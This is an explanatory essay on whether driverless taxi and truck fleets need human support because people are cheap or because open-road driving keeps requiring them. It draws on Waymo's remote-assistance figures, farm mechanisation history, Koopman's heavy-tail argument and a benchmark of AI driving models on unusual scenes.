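# Whether driverless fleets' dependence on human support is a design choice or a deep constraint

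## What people still do for driverless fleets, and what the dispute is about

A driverless fleet is a group of taxis or trucks that carry passengers or freight on public roads with no one at the wheel. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, leads the field in the United States with its taxis, and Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, hauls freight with heavy trucks. Software does the driving, but people advise the vehicles remotely, help keep their maps current, charge, clean and repair them, and retrieve them when they get stranded.

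Observers disagree about why driverless fleets still rely on people. Some think firms use people because they are cheap and available, and could replace them with known methods. Others think that moving things through an uncontrolled environment requires people somewhere in the system, however good the driving software becomes. The answer affects what driverless rides will cost and forecasts of whether AI systems could ever keep themselves running without people.

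Engineers take most of their vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. It defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together perform the entire "dynamic driving task," which consists of steering, braking, accelerating, and continuously noticing and responding to what is on the road. The task excludes everything that happens to a vehicle while it is parked, so a system can do all of the driving, in the standard's sense, while people plug the vehicle in, wash it and tow it. No current system drives everywhere. Each has an operating domain ("operational design domain" in J3016), meaning the places, roads, weather and hours for which its maker has approved it.

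### A taxi's day, and a truck's

Much of the public detail about the human work comes from letters that seven developers of driverless vehicles sent to Senator Edward Markey, who asked in February 2026 how they use remote staff. Aurora replied on 17 February, in Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), and Waymo replied the same day. Tesla, Zoox and three others followed in March. The companies had reason to present the human role as small, because Markey had raised safety concerns. They describe their procedures in some detail, but none of them gave a rate at which vehicles request help.

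A Waymo car starts an ordinary weekday in a depot, where staff charge or fuel the fleet's vehicles, clean and inspect them, calibrate their sensors and repair them. To calibrate the sensors, technicians check that each camera and each lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) points in the direction recorded in the software. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object a hundred metres away by nearly two metres.

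On the street, the car compares what it senses with a high-definition map, a detailed, pre-made record of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. When a road crew shifts a lane or a city adds a signal, the map becomes outdated, and people at the company help update it. The car travels empty between riders. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state regulators' data that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

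When a driverless car encounters a street it cannot interpret, it requests advice from a remote worker in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. When a rider leaves a mess, a remote agent can see it through a cabin camera, but only someone on site can clean it. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a contract worker from Waymo's San Francisco depots whose job had included cleaning up feces.

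When a driverless car cannot finish its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. A mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system or a departure from the operating domain can make this necessary. Depending on where the car is, it might stop on a motorway shoulder or at a kerbside. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that the term covers what the vehicle does while stopped as well as where it stops, and that J3016 leaves much of this ambiguous.

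Stopping is safer than driving on, but it leaves a car standing in the street. Often the car can set off again by itself. When it cannot, a roadside crew retrieves it by hand, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). Motional, another taxi developer, told Markey that it may send nearby field staff when remote help fails. Sometimes someone from outside the company moves the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin who climbed into a Waymo during an emergency, disengaged the driving system while in contact with the company, and drove the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode took under three minutes.

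Driverless trucking is simpler in most respects than carrying passengers. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes the usual route as a short stretch of surface streets from a freight hub, a long run on the highway and another short stretch at the far end. With no passengers, nobody has to clean soiled seats. Difficulties arise at roadworks and crash scenes, where temporary signs overrule permanent ones, and at weigh and toll stations, where the driving is easy but someone on site may want to give the driver an instruction. Aurora's remote specialists work twelve-hour day or night shifts in Texas and Pennsylvania and advise on problems such as an unusual road closure. If no one answers, the truck is meant to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora has also helped a Dallas training group start an apprenticeship in diagnostics,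 sensor calibration and vehicle repair.

The truck fleets are still small, so most of the evidence on how people and driverless vehicles work together comes from taxis. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's autonomous vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. In September, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that Aurora's rival Kodiak planned to begin driverless long-haul service by the end of the year.

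### Remote assistance and remote driving

J3016 separates two kinds of remote work, and Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) quote both definitions in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a person at a distance to a driverless vehicle, so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, a person at a distance performs some or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering and acceleration. Popular accounts often imagine this second kind, with a hidden driver at a steering wheel in a distant office.

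Shi and colleagues offer a sharper test for telling remote assistance from remote driving. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. The person is assisting if the vehicle feeds their input into the sensing or planning stage, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The distinction doesn't depend on the equipment the person uses. An agent who turned a steering wheel to indicate that the car should go round a shadow it had mistaken for an obstacle would still be assisting if the software treated the turn as information and worked out its own path.

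Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff advise but do not drive. The exception is Tesla, whose operators may take direct control as a last resort, so that a car in an awkward spot doesn't have to wait for someone to come and move it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can drive it no faster than 10. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

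The distinction matters to the dispute because it affects what would go wrong if the remote staff left. BSI (2023) excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argued in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for help may hurt a firm's economies of scale but are not a safety problem in themselves. The danger he sees is a vehicle that needs help but fails to request it. On this account, if a fleet lost its remote advisers, the main problem would be stranded cars.

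### One request, step by step

In Waymo's published example, a car reaches a construction site where oddly placed cones could mark a lane shift or a closure, and its software cannot determine which lane they are meant to close. The car sends a request to a common pool, and Waymo's system matches it with a free agent certified for that type of request.

While a request is pending, the car stays in control and either keeps driving or waits, depending on what it can see. Waymo says the vast majority of requests are resolved before any agent answers, because the obstruction clears or the car takes another look at the scene and no longer needs help. Hans and Walter instead describe remote assistance as help that a vehicle can use only after it has brought itself to a stop. Their description may fit some systems, but Waymo's account of its own cars does not support it, and Hans works for a firm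 that sells remote driving, which competes with remote assistance.

If the question is still open, the agent looks at live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional rendering of what the software detects, and can rewind the recent footage. The agent may then state which lane the cones close, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a proposed path. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 from those abroad. The whole exchange takes seconds, most of which the agent spends reading and thinking.

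Then the software checks the advice against current sensor data and accepts it, delays acting on it, or rejects it. Waymo's letter describes a recorded case in which an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. When the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed that it rejoin the street, and it did. The agent then returned to the pool of agents waiting for requests from other vehicles.

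The car's ability to reject advice protects against a careless agent, but Shi and colleagues identify a limit. If the software has detected an object in the road and the agent says the area is drivable, the car may have to disregard the object to follow the advice, which weakens its own collision avoidance at that spot. They conclude that a person should keep watching whenever advice leads a vehicle outside its operating domain.

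J3016 refers to situations that the system cannot manage, but Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra check when the software could confidently proceed. The number of requests is therefore weak evidence of how often the cars need help. Waymo treats the share of requests in which the car would otherwise have been stuck as confidential.

### Seventy agents, three thousand cars

Waymo's staffing figures come from the same letter and from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post published the same day. About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. Roughly half of Waymo's agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet of about 3,000 vehicles drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 trips each week, or about 190 miles and 19 trips per vehicle per day.

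Agents take requests from the pool one at a time and don't watch any cars between requests, so the ratio of 3,000 cars to 70 agents, about 43 to one, doesn't mean that each agent monitors 43 cars. Some of the 70 also serve on the Event Response Team, a group of senior agents in the United States who deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing.

The fleet figure of 3,000 is also misleading, because many of those vehicles are off the road at any moment. *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026* (Herger, 2026) shows about 200 Waymo cars standing in a single depot at 2:30 p.m. Waymo has the true ratio of agents to moving cars but declined to publish it, though the mileage allows a rough estimate. If we assume the cars average 15 miles an hour, 4 million miles a week take about 267,000 hours of driving, which means about 1,600 cars are moving at once on average. That would make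 one agent for every 23 moving cars, although the ratio would vary widely between a Friday evening and the early morning.

Staffed time per trip is a more useful figure. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly trips, that is a little under two minutes per trip, including the time agents spend waiting for work. Remote advice therefore takes little labour per trip, but this does not show that a fleet could operate without it.

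Waymo has grown since February, so that month's count of 70 agents can't be meaningfully compared with later fleet totals. By September, Waymo was running commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas, with more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco alone, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). By October, its fleet had reached roughly 4,000 vehicles, and it reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

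The agents are in any case a minority of the people involved. Waymo told Markey that their number "pales in comparison" with the local jobs its operations support, and it listed them:

- professional drivers who validate the technology
- mechanics who work on the vehicles
- electricians who build and maintain the charging equipment
- building workers who construct the depots
- service specialists who get the cars ready for passengers
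- security staff
- facilities managers and supervisors

Waymo offered the list as evidence of the jobs it creates, but it also shows what the fleet depends on. Most of the human work happens in depots and on the roadside. Public argument has focused instead on the remote agents, perhaps because a hidden adviser seems to undercut the word "driverless" in a way that a mechanic does not.

### What would happen if the people left

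The dispute is about what would happen if everyone who supports a fleet left for good, and its owner had money and a reasonable time to replace them with machines. No one has run this experiment. If the dependence on people is a design choice, the fleet would go back to work, because known methods could do every task and people hold the jobs only because they cost less. If it is a deep constraint, the fleet would not go back to work, because at least one essential task is beyond every known method.

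A test from AI forecasting helps make this precise. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, asks how much output a sector would lose if people could do none of its work. She writes that in every major sector the loss is, and always has been, 100%. Modern farms use far more machinery than medieval ones, but without farmers neither would produce a harvest. Cotra calls the first point at which the loss falls below 100% *adequacy*. At that point machines alone produce something, however little and however badly. The two later milestones are parity, where removing the machines would hurt more than removing the people, and supremacy, where removing the people would raise output.

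A driverless fleet looks closer to adequacy than a farm does, since its cars would keep driving for a while after the last employee went home. But an electric taxi that drives 190 miles a day needs charging about once a day, so if no one plugged the cars in, the whole fleet would stop within a week. Even with perfect robotic chargers, cars would drop out one at a time as they got stuck. If a fraction *p* of trips ends with the car stuck and nobody comes, the share of the fleet still running after *n* trips per car is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in a thousand, a number chosen only for illustration, half the cars would be stranded after about 690 trips each, or a little over five weeks at Waymo's pace. The loss from removing people therefore grows with time, and for a fleet meant to run indefinitely it is 100% today.

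Both readings predict that result, so it cannot decide between them. Without people, output falls to zero if even one necessary task has no machine in place to do it. A fleet that had automated ninety-nine of a hundred necessary tasks would stop just as completely as one that had automated none, and the missing task might be as simple as plugging in a cable. The total loss shows that at least one necessary task is not automated, but not how hard it would be to automate what remains.

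In a January 2026 post, Cotra draws the underlying distinction between what AI systems could do and what their owners have set them to do. In her example, people go on maintaining a power plant although AI-run robots could do the work. If the people then died, the plant might fail because nobody had built the robots. She expects it will be hard to notice when AI systems become adequate in a field, since no business would hand over its work as soon as machines could barely manage it. A taxi firm with affordable cleaners similarly has no reason to find out whether it could do without them.

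To tell whether the dependence is a design choice or a deep constraint, we need to know whether anyone has automated each task somewhere, at what cost and how reliably, and whether the remaining failures are shrinking. Some tasks may fall between the two, requiring no scientific discovery to automate but many years of engineering before a machine does them well enough to be left alone. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, gives an example in Cotra and Lee's joint interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

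For a task of that kind, the outcome of the experiment depends on the deadline. If the owner has only one year, the fleet stays out of service, as the deep-constraint reading predicts, but it may well run again if the owner has fifteen. Shi and colleagues report that researchers regard remote operation as a "bridging technology", which assumes that the need for it will pass. It may, but that assumption does not show that a method of replacing it exists now. A claim that people are replaceable should include a date and a price, and many claims on both sides include neither.

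Forecasters care because fleets are an early case of machines working in the open world, and some of them want to know when AI could work there without people. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died, which would require it to run its own power plants, mines and chip factories. She thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He sees a less than 10% chance of it within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree partly about the lesson of self-driving cars. Cotra believes intelligence was the main bottleneck for self-driving and expects it to be the main one for robots in general. Lee concluded that things in the physical world take longer than anyone expects. He thinks firms will keep automating 95 to 99% of a job and hiring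 a person for the rest, such as unloading the self-driving truck.

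## The case that firms use people because they are cheap and at hand

If the design-choice view is right and firms keep people only because machines would cost more, the human work should be cheap. Remote advice is the most discussed of the human jobs, so its cost is a good place to start.

### Six cents a mile

Waymo's remote agents worked 11,760 hours a week in February 2026, or one hour for about every 340 miles the fleet drove. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, remote advice costs about 6 cents a mile, or 59 cents a trip. A taxi driver on the same wage who averaged 15 miles an hour would cost $1.33 a mile. Replacing drivers with agents therefore saves more than 95% of the drivers' wages, which leaves less than 5% to save by replacing the agents too.

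Actual wages are harder to establish. The job board ZipRecruiter (2026) put average pay for Waymo jobs in the United States at $18.21 an hour in June, but that figure covers every kind of job listed under Waymo's name, so it is only a rough guide to what remote agents earn. Waymo did not tell Senator Markey what it pays its agents in either country, but about half of them work in the Philippines. If the American agents earn the ZipRecruiter average, the wage bill would be between 2.7 cents a mile, if the Philippine agents earned nothing, and 5.4 cents, if they earned the same as the Americans. This excludes supervisors, training, buildings and the vendors' margins. Even if those doubled the bill, remote advice would cost at most 11 cents a mile.

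The newsletter Understanding AI, in a passage reposted by Human Progress, called 70 agents a "surprisingly small number" for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles and said the number had big implications for Waymo's commercial viability. At $20 an hour, the agents cost about $12 million a year. A company can build a business without ever eliminating an expense of that size.

Support staff are also normal in transport. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, points out that taxi drivers radio their dispatchers in unclear situations and truckers consult fleet managers about severe weather. Nobody concludes from this that human drivers are inadequate. Miller considers it good design for a driverless car to request advice in unclear situations, since the alternatives are to stop in the road or guess.

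### When automating a task pays

A firm that wants to make money will automate a task only if the one-off cost is lower than the savings over the life of the investment:

*C* < *N* × *T* × (*h* × *w* − *r*)

Here *C* is the one-off cost of developing and installing the automated version, *T* is the number of years the firm expects to use it, and *N* is the number of vehicles. The task takes *h* hours of human work per vehicle per year at an hourly cost of *w*, and the automated version costs *r* per vehicle per year to run.

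If a task takes two hours of work per vehicle per year at $30 an hour, and a machine could do it at almost no running cost, automating it saves $60 per vehicle per year. Over five years, that is worth $0.9 million to a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and $90 million to a fleet of 300,000. A $10 million engineering project would lose money for the small fleet and easily pay for itself in the large one, although the task and the technology are the same.

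Remote advice is a much bigger item. At the February 2026 rate it took about 204 agent-hours per vehicle per year, which at $20 an hour gives the following five-year values, ignoring interest and running costs:

| Work automated | 3,000 vehicles | 20,000 vehicles | 300,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-hour task at $30 an hour | $0.9 million | $6 million | $90 million |
| All remote advice | $61 million | $408 million | $6.1 billion |
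| The last 1% of remote advice | $0.6 million | $4.1 million | $61 million |

The middle column matches the fleet Waymo reportedly plans for the end of 2027. The bottom row is the most useful for the design-choice reading. A firm that had already automated 99% of its remote advice would gain little from automating the last 1% until its fleet became very large, so it could sensibly keep a few people on for years, whether or not software could do their work.

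Fleet growth strengthens the case for automating with software more than with hardware. A firm writes a program once, but it has to buy a motor or a robot arm for every vehicle or depot, so *C* rises with *N*. If the equipment for the two-hour task costs more than $300 per vehicle, automating the task loses money over five years, however large the fleet becomes.

For example, a Waymo cannot drive away if a passenger has left a door open. According to Fortune (2026), drivers in Los Angeles who find work through Honk, an app for towing jobs, have reported earning up to $24 for closing a Waymo's door, and a tow can pay up to $80. Some drivers spend up to an hour looking for the car. Waymo has called the door problem "not too common".

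Minivans have had motorised doors for decades, so a driverless car could be built to shut its own. Suppose motorised doors added $300 to the price of a car that stays in service for five years. They would pay for themselves only if the car otherwise needed more than twelve of these $24 visits, or about one every five months. Each visit costs more than the fee, because a car that makes 19 trips a day loses most of a fare for each hour it stands idle. Even so, if passengers seldom leave doors open, paying a stranger to close them is cheaper.

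The calculations so far treat each task separately. That suits gig work, where the firm pays only when a door needs closing, but not employees, who do several tasks in a shift. A depot worker who plugs in cars can also wipe a sensor and retrieve a lost phone. If a machine took over the plugging in, the firm would still need someone on the shift for everything else, and might save nothing. One task that still needs a person can keep people doing several others that a machine could do.

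### What farmers did when cheap labour left

While a firm has cheap labour, its behaviour shows little about what it would do without it. Economists have studied two cases in which farmers lost cheap labour quite suddenly, and have traced what the farmers did next.

Between 1942 and 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico brought Mexican labourers, known as braceros, to American farms for a season at a time. The programme grew to supply almost half a million workers a year. The Kennedy administration began to price them out in March 1962 by raising the wage farmers had to pay them, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. The aim was to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

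Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether it worked by comparing how wages and employment changed after 1964 in states that had relied on braceros to different degrees. They used government archives to reconstruct each state's reliance, measured as the Mexican share of hired seasonal farm workers in 1955.

For a state where braceros had made up 30% of the seasonal workforce, their model predicted that wages would rise by about 12% if farmers changed nothing about how they farmed. It predicted a rise of about 3% if farmers could buy more of the kind of equipment they already used but could not switch to new methods or other crops. The data ruled out both predictions, as the estimated effect on wages was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Farm employment of American workers did not measurably rise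 either.

The best explanation is that farmers changed their methods where they could and otherwise grew less. California's tomato growers had used more braceros than any other growers. Machines that roughly doubled the harvest per worker had been on the market since the late 1950s, but few growers bought them while braceros were available. Once the braceros were gone, California's growers adopted the machines very quickly. Ohio's growers, who had employed almost no braceros, did not switch at that time. Machines were also available for cotton and for part of the work on sugar beets.

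Cheap labour kept farmers from using a machine that already existed, and they adopted it when labour became scarce, as the design-choice reading would predict. Congressional representatives from the states that relied on braceros supported the programme until it ended, which counts against the reverse explanation, that farmers let it die because machines had already made it unnecessary.

Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers and citrus had no comparable machine. Clemens and colleagues found that for five of these six crops, production in the states that had relied on braceros fell sharply relative to other states and stayed low, while tomato and cotton production dipped only briefly. Several years of scarce labour did not produce a machine for any of the six. This counts against a general rule that machines will appear once labour becomes expensive, though it doesn't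 prove that no one could have built them.

The tomato harvester is also weaker support for the design-choice reading than it first seems. Doubling each worker's output halves the number of workers needed for a given harvest, but the machines still needed crews. They were also unsuited to delicate tomatoes for the fresh market. A driverless fleet that halved its support staff would save money, but it would be no closer to running without people. The evidence on mechanisation is also more limited than the evidence on wages. Yearly records of tomato mechanisation exist for only two states, and Clemens and colleagues call their evidence on the mechanism "suggestive".

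The second case began with the Great Mississippi Flood of 1927, when levees broke in 145 places and water covered 26,000 square miles. White planters depended on Black labourers and sharecroppers, whose labour they kept cheap through laws restricting their movement and the threat of violence. After the flood, local planters controlled the Red Cross refugee camps, and many camps became places of forced labour and abuse. Large numbers of Black families left the flooded areas for good.

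*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) followed 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. It compared counties in the same state that had been similar before the 1927 flood but had flooded to different extents. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, and the loss persisted. There was no clear difference in the value of farm equipment in 1930, but by 1940 it was about 80% higher in the flooded counties (0.59 log points), or about 46% higher (0.38 log points) with controls for geography, such as terrain and distance from the river.

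The gap widened over time, which suggests that farmers were not simply replacing old machines destroyed by the flood with better ones. If they had been, the gap should have opened at once and then closed as farmers elsewhere replaced their own machines. Hornbeck and Naidu also compared counties near other large Southern rivers with counties farther away, and found no similar exodus or surge in equipment where there had been no great flood.

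Tractors for ploughing and planting cotton were available well before the 1930s and cut the labour in those stages by about 30%, yet Southern planters hardly used them. Part of the reason may have been that planters still needed many workers to pick the cotton, so they hired them for the whole year. With those workers already on the farm, a tractor saved little. The manager of a driverless fleet's depot faces the same problem when one job on a shift still needs a person, because automating that person's other jobs then saves little.

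The planters preferred cheap labour to machines, and bought machines after they lost it. They tried to force workers to return from the camps, and land values didn't jump after the flood, as they might have if landowners had expected to profit from mechanising. Even with machines, the planters still used workers. White workers moved in, and the total population of the flooded counties hardly changed.

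The farm cases support the claim that people can keep doing work that an existing machine could do. They also give a rough idea of how long the switch to machines takes, since it took a few years for California's tomatoes and more than a decade in the Mississippi Delta. No farm in either case kept producing after losing all of its workers.

### How long a capability can go unused

Ajeya Cotra's example of a future power plant, where people still do maintenance that AI-run robots could do, is similar to the unused tractor. She doesn't expect this to last. In Planned Obsolescence she predicts that once AI systems have the necessary capabilities, the AI industry will deploy them widely within about two years, despite regulation, cultural resistance and physical obstacles.

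Her reasons are specific to that industry. It sells less to consumers than a taxi firm does, faces less regulation, and has a culture that favours new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she guesses that chip designers do the same. If suppliers lag, AI companies can take over parts of the supply chain. If the capabilities are still several years away, earlier AI systems will have automated much of the industry by then, so companies could install the next generation quickly. She calls the subject an open research problem.

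In terms of the inequality above, Cotra expects automation to be worth far more than the wages it saves. A chip factory that automates to get ahead of its rivals gains output and time, which matter far more than the cost of a technician. The planters in the Delta were not in such a race, which may be why they took so long to adopt tractors.

Taxi fleets fall somewhere between the two. Waymo has competitors, plans to grow quickly, and has a culture as keen on technology as any. But it carries the public on city streets and is overseen by regulators, so it lacks two of the conditions behind Cotra's short delay. Her estimate could be right for AI companies and still too short for taxis. The delay she estimates also begins only once the capability exists, so her estimate is not evidence that a machine can already do the work of Waymo's remote agents or roadside crews.

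### Would not, or could not

The whole economic argument has the same gap. Cheap labour explains why a firm would not automate a task, but it does not show that the firm could. Suppose a task costs a fleet $50,000 a year. The firm would use people if known methods could automate the task for $10 million, and it would also use people if no known method could automate it at any price, so seeing people do the task doesn't show which is true. The low price of labour therefore refutes one argument for a deep constraint, that firms must need people because they still employ them, but it doesn't show that firms could do without them.

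The more money a firm could save by automating a task, the less plausible it is that low wages explain why people still do it. At 300,000 vehicles, remote advice at the February 2026 rate would cost about $1.2 billion a year, and a firm that kept paying that much would probably be doing so because its software could not take over the work. Waymo doesn't expect to pay at that rate, and told Markey in a letter that improvements to the driving system have materially reduced requests per mile and that staffing will change accordingly. Waymo is evidently working to reduce the need for advice even though it is cheap, so indifference to the cost cannot be the main reason it still uses agents.

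Rare situations are the hardest to judge, because automating them saves little money and they provide little training data. Suppose a situation arises once in a million miles and takes an agent ten minutes to resolve. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would meet it about 200 times a year, pay about $700 in wages to handle it, and collect about 200 examples from which its software could learn. If the situation arises once in 100 million miles, Waymo would spend about $7 a year on it and collect two examples. People will handle that rarer situation whether the firm lacks the motive or the ability to automate it, and outsiders cannot tell which it lacks.

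The savings from replacing human support and the number of training examples both grow with mileage, so a fleet that drives a hundred times as far gets a hundred times as much of each. The support agents help produce those examples. Motional told Markey in a letter that plans its staff have reviewed can become training data, which the company hopes will reduce the need for help later. The work a firm pays its agents to do may therefore help the firm replace them.

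Defenders of the design-choice reading also have a good reply to the calculations about rare tasks: no one would automate such tasks one at a time. A single improvement to the driving software might handle thousands of unusual situations, and the firm would weigh its cost against the combined savings. In a fleet of 300,000, automating even the last 1% of remote advice would be worth $61 million over five years. But this reply depends on the software generalising to situations it has not met, which is a claim about the technology's capabilities rather than the cost of labour.

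Miller relies on that claim without defending it. He writes that each unfamiliar case a driving system resolves becomes training data that makes future interventions unnecessary, and also that the range of possible driving scenarios is "effectively infinite". Both can be true if new scenarios mostly resemble old ones. If many do not, a fleet can keep learning from every case and still meet situations in which it needs a person.

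## The case that an open world requires people

The case that driverless fleets will keep needing people depends heavily on whether new road situations resemble old ones. Its supporters think the open road produces more kinds of trouble than any software can learn to handle, so people must deal with the rest. They add that much of this work is physical and must be done on site, that one task left undone can stop a whole fleet, and that earlier machines described as autonomous also kept needing people.

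### Surprises that are rare one by one

Vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman has argued since 2018 that road surprises may have a "heavy tail", meaning that there are a huge number of different kinds, each rare but together common. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that such a tail could defeat a "drive/fail/fix" process, in which engineers wait for a car to fail and then fix the fault.

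Koopman (2018) gave a numerical example in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop. I have divided his mileages by 100 to make it easier to follow. Suppose one city has 100 kinds of surprise that can defeat a driverless car, each occurring once per million miles, and another has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. Cars in both cities would meet a surprise every 10,000 miles on average, so passengers would notice no difference.

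Now suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in each city and meets about 1,000 surprises, and its engineers then permanently fix every kind they saw. In the first city, each of the 100 kinds turns up about ten times, and the chance that even one has gone unseen is below half a percent, so the rate of surprises falls almost to zero. In the second city, nearly every surprise is of a new kind. The engineers make about 1,000 fixes, ten times as many as in the first city, but cut the rate of surprises by only 1%, from one every 10,000 miles to one every 10,100.

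How much this matters depends on how rare each kind of surprise is. At its February 2026 pace, Waymo would need a little over three years to halve the rate of surprises in the second city, and a fleet of 20,000 cars driving as many miles per car would need six months. With Koopman's original figures, in which each of the 100,000 kinds occurs once per 100 billion miles, the larger fleet would need fifty years. Nobody knows which set of figures is closer to the truth, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution".

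One reason to expect very rare kinds of situations is that, as *What's Hard About Long Tails?* explains, the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. Twenty features that are each present or absent give about a million combinations, and forty give about a trillion. If the combinations differ in ways that matter, fixing how a vehicle handles one does not help it handle the others.

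Some edge cases differ from familiar scenes in ways that change what a car should do. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares two scenes with a person, a pole and a stop sign. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross, then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Koopman also recalls seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down, then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he hadn't been able to see. He would have caught the leash if he had driven between them.

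Koopman thinks companies probably won't solve this problem in the foreseeable future. In his view, they have already conceded this by hiring remote assistants, whose common sense makes up for what the software lacks. But he notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so remote staff can help only in the unusual situations that the car recognises as difficult.

### Whether one fix covers many kinds

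Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. The best reply is that learned systems generalise, so a car that has learned to give way to fire engines may also give way to an unfamiliar type of ambulance. If the 100,000 kinds of surprise in the second city fell into 1,000 families, and fixing one member fixed the whole family, 10 million miles would remove about 63% of the surprises instead of 1%.

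A software fix can also fail to cover even one kind of situation. In 2025, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had come after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). School officials had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

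School buses are common, so rarity doesn't explain the failure. Koopman suspects that companies increasingly use a single large network to do most of the driving, and that recurring errors in such networks are hard to correct, though he calls this speculation. The problem may have eased since then. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

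At least one of the violations was a person's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January. The car prompted a remote agent in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, who was there to supply common sense, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

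Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, collected 1,000 unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They scored the paths that AI models planned through these scenes from 0 (a crash) to 10 (driving like an expert). Three older driving models averaged between 2.7 and 3.5, and four newer ones, which reason before they act, averaged between 3.1 and 5.1. A score of 4 typically means the path was safe but ignored the route instruction, for example by going straight instead of turning right.

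The same tests included three general-purpose AI models not trained specifically for driving: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three averaged between 3.6 and 4.2, higher than any of the older models built for driving. General knowledge evidently carries over to rare road scenes, which the reply to Koopman requires. Even so, Wagner and colleagues call generalisation to their scenes "still limited". Their tests did not simulate how other traffic would react, and they used publicly available driving models, so the scores are weak evidence about Waymo's own software.

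Some of the failures look more like an engineering fault than a limit on what machines can understand, because the models often worked out what to do but failed to turn it into the right movement. The stated plan and the planned path disagreed in 50 to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. For eight of the ten models that produced explicit reasoning, following the stated plan would have given better results. The exceptions were the two best planners, whose paths were better than their stated reasons.

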